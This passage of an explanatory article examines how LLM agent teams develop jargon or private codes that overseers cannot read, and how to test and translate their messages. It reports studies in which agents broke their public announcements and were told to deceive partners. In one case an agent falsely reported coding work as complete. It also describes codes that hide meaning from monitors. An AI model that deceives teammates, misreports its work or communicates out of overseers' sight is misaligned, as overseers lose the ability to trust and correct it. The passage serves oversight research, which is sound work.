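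LLM agents seem to follow some of the same patterns without any training. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) tracks the names agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. Adoption was linked to exposure and was highest near the agent that coined the name. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions. Moving agents between a company's teams might therefore keep the teams from developing separate jargons, though it could also spread one team's jargon to all of them.

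That possibility shows the limit of mixing agents with other agents. If 15 agents share a language, an overseer has one language to learn instead of 15, but it may be just as hard to understand. A simple statistical program could recover some information about the items' positions and values from the foraging agents' symbols at better than chance, but a person reading those strings of digits from 0 to 3 could not.

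Partners can also get information without messages. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues switched off the symbols, agents that could see each other move succeeded 60% of the time in a hard version of the task, compared with 40% for agents that couldn't. Agents with symbols succeeded 85% of the time. Under strict rules about wording, agents could start to coordinate partly through behaviour that doesn't appear in their messages.

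### Replacing agents without losing the language

Teams change over time as developers retire old models and add new ones. In a Leiden University thesis, Dziewonski studied this with groups of up to 20 agents playing referential games. Groups with fixed members reliably developed a shared language. Once members were being replaced, the language drifted and later generations understood earlier ones less and less. This happened at every replacement rate and group size tested, although smaller groups and slower replacement delayed it.

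Dziewonski also varied how readily agents changed their habits. If all the agents changed slowly, they couldn't adapt to newcomers, and if all changed quickly, the language never settled. The best arrangement had flexible young agents and stable old ones, so newcomers did most of the adapting. The Facebook researchers had used an extreme form of this when they trained one bot against a partner that never learnt. A team of LLM agents could do the same by keeping a few members whose weights and writing instructions never change. Those members should write plainly, because this would preserve whatever language they use.

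Passing a language on can also damage it in ways that don't show up in success rates. In *Searching for Structure*, for example, some words came to cover several meanings. Such a language may be easier for the next agents to learn, but it isn't much use to an overseer who can't tell which meaning is intended. Colour words in the Gothenburg game improved when agents both inherited a language and had to use it, which suggests that each generation needs tasks in which ambiguous messages lead to failure.

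The need to communicate doesn't always stop agents from using one word for several things. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs of LLM agents reused words even within a single generation. When naming 27 pictures, the agents used about 17 different words on average, and pairs of people used about 23. One explanation the researchers offer is that the receiver had only four pictures to choose from, so a vague word was often good enough. A developer could make the choices more alike, so that a word with two meanings would lead to mistakes.

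### Putting people in the conversation

The same experiment tested what happens when a person helps to shape the language. Every player began with made-up words such as "watopo" for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. There were 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of LLM agents and 15 mixed pairs. The model, Llama 3 70B, did not train during the experiment but kept a list of words and meanings in its prompt and updated it as it played. The people in mixed pairs at first believed their partner was a person, and nine of the 15 still thought so at the end.

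Pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the last. Mixed pairs, with one person and one LLM, reached 66%. This was the lowest of the three groups but far above the 25% expected from guessing, and they were still improving when the game ended. Their languages were more like those of the human pairs than those of the LLM pairs, with shorter words, more variety and fewer words with several meanings. The model adapted more than the person did.

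This is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer a team's language, since one person was enough to do it. But a human-like language isn't necessarily readable. People in the experiment used several forms for the same thing and varied their word order, and the mixed pairs' languages had less regular structure than those of the LLM pairs. One human pair wrote "pufepufe" for two green shapes, and an outsider might or might not guess the meaning from a few examples. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured how human-like the languages were but didn't measure how well a newcomer could read them.

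They conclude that language models need training that includes interaction with people, and suggest using successful communication as the reward. The main obstacle is time. A session of about 70 minutes produced 120 exchanges. At that rate, the million games that the Brussels and Namur agents played would take more than 9,000 hours of people's time.

A model could stand in for the person in most of those games. Like a human checker, it could pick up the agents' jargon, so the developer would have to start each session with a fresh copy. Otherwise the agents would earn rewards even for messages that only a reader who knew the jargon could understand.

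## Testing whether messages mean what they appear to say

Suppose the checking agent in the warehouse writes that a delivery was two boxes short, and the paying agent holds the payment. The paying agent may have acted on the message, or it may have ignored it and looked up the same delivery record. The log looks the same either way, so an evaluator has to run tests to find out what effect the message had. The tests that take the least work start with the log, and those that take the most put a person into the team.

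### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two requirements for communication between agents. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening if other agents' messages change what it does.

A simple measure of signalling is the mutual information between a message and some fact about the sender, such as what it saw or what it does next. If half of all deliveries are short and the agent checking them always reports correctly, each report carries one bit of information about the delivery. If the agent writes "complete" every time, its reports carry no information. The measure therefore detects empty messages, but it doesn't detect false ones. An agent that always reported the opposite of the truth would also score one bit, because anyone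 who knew its habit could work out what had happened.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured how much LLM agents' messages in a repeated prisoner's dilemma revealed about the sender's next move beyond what the previous moves had shown. Messages from agents told not to take advantage of others carried 0.50 bits of this extra information, and those from agents that simply tried to maximise their score carried 0.49. Messages from agents told to deceive carried only 0.02 bits, because these agents usually promised to cooperate whatever they were about to do.

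Accurate messages can also score low. An agent may be reporting something it saw earlier, while the evaluator compares the message with the agent's next move. An agent that always cooperates and always announces it will also score zero, because its partner could already predict the move.

To measure listening, an evaluator can keep the receiver's situation the same, vary the message and compare the receiver's actions. If the paying agent holds 90% of payments after "short" and 10% after "complete", the message changes the rate by 80 percentage points. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead trained a program to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. This method is easier because it needs only a log, but the prediction can succeed even when the agent ignores the messages. If both warehouse agents can see that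 a delivery is short, the message will predict the held payment even if the paying agent never reads it.

Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can signal to each other without listening. They trained pairs of small neural networks on games with two, four or eight actions per player and payoffs that changed every round. The players could exchange symbols before acting. An agent's symbol came to predict its own next move, so anyone reading the log would have thought the agents were announcing their plans. The researchers then trained new pairs in which each agent received a random symbol instead of its partner's message.

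| Actions per player | Signalling score: real messages delivered | Signalling score: random symbols delivered | Signalling score: separate networks for acting and messaging | Games in which changing the message had almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

Agents signalled just as much when their messages could not reach anyone. This happened because one network chose both the action and the message, so the computation for choosing an action also affected the symbol it sent. When separate networks chose the action and the message, most of the signalling disappeared. The partner had little use for the symbols anyway, because both players could see all the payoffs and work out each other's likely moves from those.

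Even agents that both signal and listen may not be communicating usefully. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for signaling and for listening to help them start using a channel. They point out that much of what a sender knows is irrelevant to the task, and that most ways of reacting to messages do harm.

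### Choosing a fair comparison

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a message by replacing it with another that looks normal and checking whether the agent's behavior changes, as Cheng and colleagues did with latent messages. This is better than deleting the message. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on deletion because a neural network may fail when its input looks unlike anything in its training, even if the message contained nothing useful.

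*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tested how messages affect rule-breaking in teams of four LLM agents, using tasks that an agent could complete alone without breaking the rules. Delivering the team's real messages raised the rate of rule violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with hiding them, and by 16.4 points compared with delivering a placebo message in the same format. So about four points of the increase came from receiving any message in that format, and the rest came from the content of the real messages. The tasks were artificial and involved a single action, so these figures don't show how often deployed teams break rules.

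Replacing a message can also reveal effects that cancel out. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* found that a latent message lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school mathematics by only 1 point. A message about a different question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, while using the right message instead of the wrong one raised it by 5.17. The test used just 100 questions, and both effects had the opposite sign in a larger model, though the larger model's results could have been due to chance.

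The team's final score may be too coarse a measure in any case. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each added a feature to the same software, working on separate copies. Letting them exchange messages made no significant difference to how often they succeeded, but for most models it reduced conflicts between their edits. The agents used the messages well enough to divide up the lines of code. In one case they agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, and the result failed.

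The evaluator also has to track more than the receiver's next action, because a message can affect later ones. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that replacing one received symbol lowered the receiver's chance of acting correctly two decisions later by 45 percentage points when no newer message had arrived.

### Changing what a message says

Once the evaluator knows that messages affect the receiver's actions, they can test whether it acts on the meaning a person would see. Before editing a message, the evaluator writes down how the receiver's action should change. If the checking agent's "hold the payment" becomes "release the payment", the paying agent should release it. If "two boxes short" becomes "short by two boxes", the paying agent should act as it did before. When a harmless rewording does change the action, the wording probably carries something a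 person would miss. Because LLM agents vary from run to run, the evaluator needs to run the original and each edited version several times.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, ran this test on teams in which one agent drafted an answer and another, with its own evidence, gave the final one. They reversed the draft's conclusion but kept its citations and step-by-step layout. In all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark, spoiling a correct conclusion lowered the receiver's accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it, so the receivers were responding to what the messages said.

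The researchers then changed only the final answer and the sentence stating the conclusion, so the rest of the draft still supported the original answer. This had a significant effect in four of nine combinations. A person checking such a message might study the argument closely, while the receiver gave considerable weight to the last line.

A message can pass this test and still be wrong. Across the study, receivers abandoned 297 (11%) of the 2,667 answers they got right without a message, and 32% in the worst combination. In 77 of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues audited, the receiver had adopted the sender's particular wrong answer, so those messages were faithful even though they were wrong. Telling the receiver to prioritize its own evidence didn't help.

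### Giving the messages to an outside reader

The tests so far show whether the agents understand each other. To find out whether people can understand them, an evaluator needs outside readers who are new to the team's jargon, as Emergence World's reviewers may not have been. The evaluator must also decide whether to tell readers that the agents might be using a code, because being told this made a large difference to the model receivers in Carmeli and colleagues' game.

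A referential game gives a convenient score. Suppose the sender describes one of ten pictures, so a guess is right 10% of the time. The intended receiver picks the right picture 90% of the time, and an outside reader picks it 60% of the time. The share of the receiver's advantage over chance that the reader recovers is:

(60 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 62.5%

This ratio is only an illustration, and it leaves out a good deal:

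- It rewards bad communication. If the receiver scored 30% and the reader 25%, the reader would recover 75% of the advantage, although neither understood much.
- It treats all messages alike. A reader who understood every routine message and no warnings could still score well.
- It assumes that a reader without the message would be right 10% of the time. If one picture stands out, people may choose it anyway, so some readers should play without seeing the messages.
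- It depends on the alternatives. A reader can pick out the only dog among ten pictures from a very vague description.

With 100 trials, a score of 60% could easily be off by ten points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. Asking readers what they think each message means also helps, because someone may choose the right picture for the wrong reason, and a confident wrong answer is more worrying than an admission of confusion.

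Using a model as the reader is much cheaper, but the results may not apply to people. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested whether models that process images and text could follow recorded conversations in which people identified objects for each other. The participants matched the objects perfectly in every round, but the models did not. The models were at a disadvantage because they took no part in the conversation, but the result shows that a model can fail to follow messages that were clear to the people using them. Conversely, a model may understand another model's abbreviations better than a person would.

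### Why structure scores are not enough

Recruiting readers takes time, so researchers often calculate how orderly a language is instead. The most popular score is topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two things are and how different the messages about them are. A high score means similar things get similar messages.

The game with four coloured shapes shows why a high score doesn't establish that messages are readable. The score is the correlation between the number of features that differ between two shapes and the number of letters that differ between their two-letter messages. The eight codes that use one position for colour and the other for shape all score a perfect 1, and the remaining sixteen score −0.5. But "AA" can mean any of the four shapes, depending on which of the eight perfect codes is in use. A high score therefore shows that a code is worth trying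 to decode, but not what any of its messages mean. A language can also be readable without a high score. For example, "Release the payment" and "Do not release the payment" look alike but mean opposite things.

The score also describes only the sender's side. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), one part of a message gave the type of clothing and another its colour. The study then replaced a familiar colour word with one that the receiver didn't know, as if "dress, red" had become "dress, rouge". The receiver at first got no information from the message, not even that it was about a dress, because it had learnt each combination as a single unit. A person who had correctly worked out the two parts would still have been wrong about how the receiver used them.

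Researchers have often assumed that invented codes made of separate symbols are easier for people to interpret than lists of continuous numbers. In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) judged that this assumption still needed testing and found that few studies had shown invented languages to people. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still described such languages as more interpretable.

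Some newer evidence suggests that using separate symbols is not enough to make messages readable. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told LLM agents to send each other ten numbers of up to three digits, with no assigned meaning, before choosing a move. The receivers' choices depended on their partners' numbers but, in single-round games, showed no dependence on random numbers that the researchers inserted. The agents often reused figures from the game's payoffs, yet the messages were mostly hard for people to interpret. Symbols may still be easier to read than latent messages, which the study didn't test.

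### Putting a person in an agent's place

A person who replaces an agent has to write messages as well as understand them, whereas an outside reader only has to understand them. Replacing an agent is the most direct test of whether a person could take over, but the person may fail because they can't follow the language, lack background that never appeared in the messages, or are bad at the job.

When a person takes an agent's place in a team and struggles, two comparisons help to show whether the cause is missing background or the team's language. The first puts a new copy of the agent, without its memory, in the same place. If the copy struggles as much as the person did, missing background is a likely cause. The second has the person do the same job in a team that writes in plain English. If the person does well there, the original team's language is probably the cause.

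Existing experiments show that people can learn to work with agents, which is easier than taking over halfway through a job. In the experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, the people who played with LLM agents had helped to shape the language from the start. In some of the studies that Boldt and Mortensen review, people had a labelled map of the agents' messages. Success in those studies shows that people can understand the team when they have the map, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test whenever the language changed.

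The agents should not know that a person has joined. The Fermat agents wrote in dense shorthand to each other and switched to plain prose when a person asked a question. If agents did the same during the test, they would show that they can write for people, but their ordinary messages might still be unreadable.

### Plain English that doesn't match what agents do

Messages in fluent English can easily pass the reader test and still mislead. LLM agents are good at writing plausible sentences, but those sentences may not describe what the sender will do or what the receiver will act on. Research has also shown that ordinary-looking text can carry hidden content.

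*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents planned in private, what they announced and what they did. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. How often agents acted against their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did this in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, but it did 61.9% of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across the games.

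In one game, diners split a bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. Llama agents went against their announcements 98.4% of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents went against theirs 96.7% of the time and ended up ordering the expensive dish. An overseer who took the announcements literally would have been wrong about nearly every order in both groups. Yet the Llama agents each earned 2.99 points per round, compared with 2.00 for the GPT agents, so a false message isn't always a sign that an agent is exploiting its teammates.

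Short tests can be badly misleading. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the dining game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Results from one model also may not apply to a mixed team. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk, which left some agents consistently better off than others for all ten rounds. An evaluator would have to repeat the message-change test for each pairing, because the same sentence can lead two receivers to act differently.

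Reading the agents' private reasoning helps in some cases. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. In the volunteering game, however, only 4.5% of the GPT-5.2 agents' breaches were in their private plans. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect what drives the model.

Two other experiments support that caution. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models departed from a public announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of the models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. The researchers had written the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that a program that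 looked at the words in these agents' private reasoning detected the intention to lie no better than chance. A program that read the model's internal activations separated sincere promises from false ones perfectly, but only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, so the result needs repeating on a more balanced set.

Agents in those games could gain by misleading each other, but messages can also be unreliable when everyone wants the same result. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures from their coding tasks by hand. In 32% of them, the main cause was an agent that didn't do what it had promised. In another 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that the work was complete, but the check was missing from the combined code. Its partner had relied on the report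 because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code. The strongest models in this test were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may be more dependable.

Every message in that exchange was easy to read. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste part of their code into their messages instead of only reporting that it is done. This would give the partner and anyone reading the log something to check.

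## Translating drifted messages and restoring readability

Suppose new readers can no longer follow the warehouse agents' messages, though the agents still hold the right payments. The designer can translate the code, document what it means, or change the conditions that keep the agents using it. It makes sense to try translation and documentation first because they don't change how the agents work, while changing the conditions may destroy the coordination that made the code useful.

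### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

Translation programs usually learn from texts that exist in two languages, but no such texts exist for a code that agents have just invented. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, avoided this problem for small networks that sent each other lists of 64 numbers. They treated a message and an English phrase as equivalent if both would give a listener the same belief about the sender's situation.

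The method needs examples of agents playing a game and of people describing the same situations in words. From these, it estimates how likely each situation is after each message and after each phrase. It then translates a message as the phrase with the smallest difference, averaged over the contexts in which the message occurs. In any one context, the difference is the sum, over all the sender's possible situations, of:

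p(situation after the message) × log [p(situation after the message) ÷ p(situation after the phrase)]

Suppose the checking agent sends "K" only when goods are damaged. People say "something is wrong" equally often for damaged goods and for missing boxes, so a listener would put the chance of damage at one half. When people say "boxes are missing", the real problem is damage only one time in 16. The difference from "K" is log₂ 2 = 1 bit for the first phrase and log₂ 16 = 4 bits for the second, so the method translates "K" as "something is wrong".

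Either phrase would make the paying agent hold the payment. A translator that matched only the listener's actions could therefore give an overseer a message that boxes were missing when they weren't. Andreas and colleagues matched beliefs instead because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. They also proved that matching beliefs limits the loss in performance. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who acts sensibly on translated messages loses at most √(2D), where D is the difference in beliefs, measured in natural logarithms. A difference of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2, but a difference of 0.5 limits it only to 1, the largest loss possible in the game.

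The method beat a more conventional one at naming colours and describing birds. It did less well on a driving game, in which two cars that can't see each other must avoid a collision. A listener heard one message and chose which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Speaker and listener in the driving game | Correct |
|---|---|
| Agent to agent, untranslated | 85% |
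| Person to simulated person, untranslated | 77% |
| Person to agent, translated | 61% |
| Agent to simulated person, translated | 57% |

The last row, which is the one that matters to an overseer, is only slightly better than chance. The simulated person was an imperfect substitute for real people, agreeing with their judgements 77% of the time. The method can also choose only from phrases that people have used, so if agents report something people never mention, the closest phrase may still be wrong. A company that has automated an office job may at least have old messages between the people who used to do it, which could supply relevant phrases.

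### Detecting the rules of a code

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes an algorithm that doesn't need human conversations. It takes the agents' messages and a list of properties of whatever the sender saw.

| Delivery | Message |
|---|---|
| Short, supplier A | 7-4-1 |
| Short, supplier B | 7-4-2 |
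| Complete, supplier A | 7-9-1 |
| Complete, supplier B | 7-9-2 |

1. Group the messages by one property, such as whether the delivery was short.
2. In each group, find the positions where the symbol never changes. These are 7 and 4 for short deliveries, and 7 and 9 for complete ones.
3. If several positions change together from group to group, treat them as a single combination. There are none here.
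4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in every group, which removes the 7.

The second position is left, with 4 for short and 9 for complete. Grouping by supplier in the same way explains the third position.

The researchers tested ASRD on a referential game between a speaker and a listener. Some of the pictures showed two shapes, which could be filled or empty, in different relative positions. In one version of the game, the messages had ten symbols, seven of which never changed. ASRD linked the other three to the shapes and to whether they were filled. For example, 10-10-10 meant two different filled shapes. ASRD found nothing that expressed the shapes' relative position. That could help an overseer learn what the agents weren't telling each other, although the agents might have expressed position in a way that ASRD can't detect.

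However, these agents were not good at the game. The listener chose the right picture 23.5% of the time in that version and 36.0% in the best one. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95% of the time, but the messages had almost no regular structure. One speaker used a whole string of symbols for a single idea such as skateboarding. ASRD's results were clearest where communication was poor, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle with codes like that speaker's.

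A working team would be much harder to decode. LLM agents' messages vary in length, so "the third position" has no stable meaning, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might report. With the shape pictures, the researchers dropped any message that a speaker used for less than 15% of the pictures of one combination. In the warehouse, that filter might discard a rare message about a forged invoice. And because ASRD analyzes only what the speaker sends, an evaluator would still have to test whether the listener uses it.

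*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) introduces CSAR, an algorithm that doesn't need symbols to be in fixed positions. It finds the string of symbols and the meaning that provide the most information about each other, adds the pair to a dictionary, removes it from the messages and repeats. In one game, it found that "32" meant a circle, "7, 7" meant "not blue" and "6, 12, 6, 12" meant "green or yellow". An observer looking for one word per colour would have missed the last two. CSAR still has to be given the meaning of each complete message, and its results are worst when there are few messages or when the meaning of a string can't be divided among its parts.

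### Glossaries for people and for models

Readers may need only a dictionary to understand jargon made of ordinary words. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes a translator for "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code and other coding agents. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at Waterloo, built the translator, which includes a dictionary of expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". Most of the words come from existing technical fields, but the messages are hard to read because agents draw on many fields at once and pack complicated relationships into very short statements. The translator has had over a million views on X, which suggests that people want one but doesn't show that its translations are right.

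Agents can also maintain the glossary. A designer could require them to define a term before using it, but definitions go out of date when usage changes. Agents that combine pieces of words also need to record the rules for combining them. To check whether the glossary helps, the designer can repeat the reader test with only half of the readers using it and see whether they do better than the others.

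Models need much less help than people to read drifted messages. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have proposed new languages, and one study found that models could learn these languages from short descriptions. Models can read some codes without any description. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress text for another model, using any mixture of languages, emoji and mathematical symbols. When two agents wrote to each other this way, their messages were 39% shorter and the agents kept 96.6% of their original score. But university students did worse at answering questions about compressed texts than about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

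A code that a model learns easily may therefore still be unreadable to a person. But the result suggests that a model could translate such codes, at least when their symbols have public meanings. "H2" has no public meaning, so the model would need a key or a record of how agents had used it.

The interpreter also can't restore what the sender left out. Six models answered 93% to 97% of questions correctly from one set of original texts, but only 69% to 77% from versions that Kimi had compressed. Kimi did no better than the others with its own compressed texts, so the compression had probably removed some of the information. An interpreter might fill such a gap with a plausible guess.

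### Turning internal states into sentences

Latent communication contains no words to put in a glossary. The most direct way to read it would be to turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close and also improves the reconstructor.

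The descriptions helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another test, the descriptions suggested that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

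The details in these descriptions are often wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four verbalisers that Anthropic had released. For each one, more than 75% of the claims either contradicted the text the model was reading or had no support in it. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Even so, a different model could use the descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The 75% figure may exaggerate the problem, because a model's activations can represent something that isn't in the text, such as a planned rhyme.

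Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme of a description is usually right even when its details are false. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. In the warehouse, an overseer might learn that a message was about a missing delivery but get the supplier's name wrong.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pass a natural language autoencoder's test of success without being true. Reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, two agents with a private code can use a message like "H2" as long as the receiver knows what to do with it.

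The verbaliser and reconstructor can develop a private code of their own. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained pairs on artificial stories and market scenes whose true contents were known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Most of that dependence disappeared when Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. An overseer can run the same reader test on the translator.

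Dingeto also changed individual claims in descriptions from one of the released verbalisers. Of the 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a detectable difference to the reconstruction when changed. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher, but the score clearly depends much more on the gist than on the details.

The summaries used to start training may also affect the descriptions. Claude writes these summaries, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that replaced them with deliberately implausible ones. Lek and colleagues report that different starting points led to similar reconstruction scores, even though some descriptions were less plausible. Their own training method slowed the growth of false claims but didn't eliminate them.

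Dingeto proposes training the model itself to keep certain facts easy to read. During training, small additional predictors try to read these facts directly from its activations. In the artificial scenes, the private codes disappeared with almost no loss of language ability. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, a separate detector reliably distinguished true claims from false ones, even when an adversary had edited the descriptions to hide lies. But verbalisers still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time, and the designer must decide in advance which facts will matter.

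A verbaliser might also stop working when a developer retrains the agent, but the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that verbalisers still worked on lightly retrained copies of their models, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies that each hid a different secret word. Given the same input text, the verbaliser produced a different answer for each copy, so it can't simply have been rewriting the input.

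All of these experiments decoded activations within one model. LatentMAS agents pass on keys and values from every layer, whereas these verbalisers read one layer at a time, so the method would need adapting and retesting. Even an accurate translation might explain only part of a message's effect. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, latent messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems by 15 points, but 8.3 of those remained when the message came from a different problem.

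### Changing what keeps the code in use

If translation isn't reliable enough, the designer can require a plain-language version beside each coded message. The agents on Prove2Me did something similar, describing every formal statement in ordinary words. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, writing both versions would cost $1,800 if the other agents read only the code. Plain messages alone would cost $2,400, and the code alone would cost $600 (excluding the key).

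Having agents write a plain version alongside each drifted message should preserve their coordination, but a mistake in the plain version would never affect their work, so they would have no reason to correct it. The designer could sometimes deliver only the plain version and check whether the receiver acts the same way. The agents would then need to write accurate plain versions to do their job, though this is still a proposal.

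Removing the penalty for long messages is simpler, but it may not make messages readable again. GlossoGen's evidence that the penalty matters is about how codes begin, and agents that already share a code may keep using it because it works. Emergence World's agents developed jargon without any such penalty. Longer messages could also slow down a team that has to act quickly.

Clearing the agents' memories would remove the examples they imitate, but it could also remove unfinished plans, warnings and lessons from past mistakes. It would do little good if the coded language survived in shared files or if training had built it into the models. A less destructive option would be to translate the agents' notes into plain language, have someone check the translation, and restart the agents from the corrected copy. Whether the agents would then keep writing plainly is an open question.

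The evidence on new partners is mixed. New generations made colour names more human-like in the University of Gothenburg experiment, but newcomers in GlossoGen learnt the existing code, and replacing members made the language drift in Dziewonski's groups. Adding a person seems more promising, given the results of the mixed pairs in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' game, though those pairs' low success rate suggests that a team might work less well while it adjusts. The person should be someone who doesn't know the code and whose understanding affects whether the task succeeds, because otherwise the agents could keep using their code.

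### When to intervene

Researchers have tested most parts of the following procedure separately, but not the whole:

1. Save a random sample of messages every few days from the start, along with what the sender knew and what the receiver did next. Add extra messages about rare or costly decisions. These records will also be the raw material for any translation.
2. Repeat the reader test on each sample with people who haven't seen the team's messages before.
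3. Set the acceptable rate of misunderstanding according to what a mistake would cost.
4. If the rate is too high, translate the messages and test the translations on new readers. Also give some translations to a receiver in place of the originals, and check that it acts as it did before.
5. If the translations fail, restrict the channel to plain language or a fixed format, beginning with the messages that can do the most harm. Until that works, have a person approve any action that the team can't undo.

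For the third step, suppose a code saves $200 a week, an overseer checks 1,000 messages a week, and one misreading in 100 lets a mistake through. If a mistake costs $50, each misreading costs 50 cents on average, and the code is worth keeping if the overseer misreads fewer than 400 messages a week, or 40%. If a mistake costs $5,000, the limit is four messages a week, or 0.4%.

A limit that low is hard to test, because readers would have to understand about 750 sampled messages without error before the designer could be reasonably confident that the true error rate was below 0.4%. When the stakes are this high, requiring plain language from the start is probably less work than repeatedly proving that a code is still readable.
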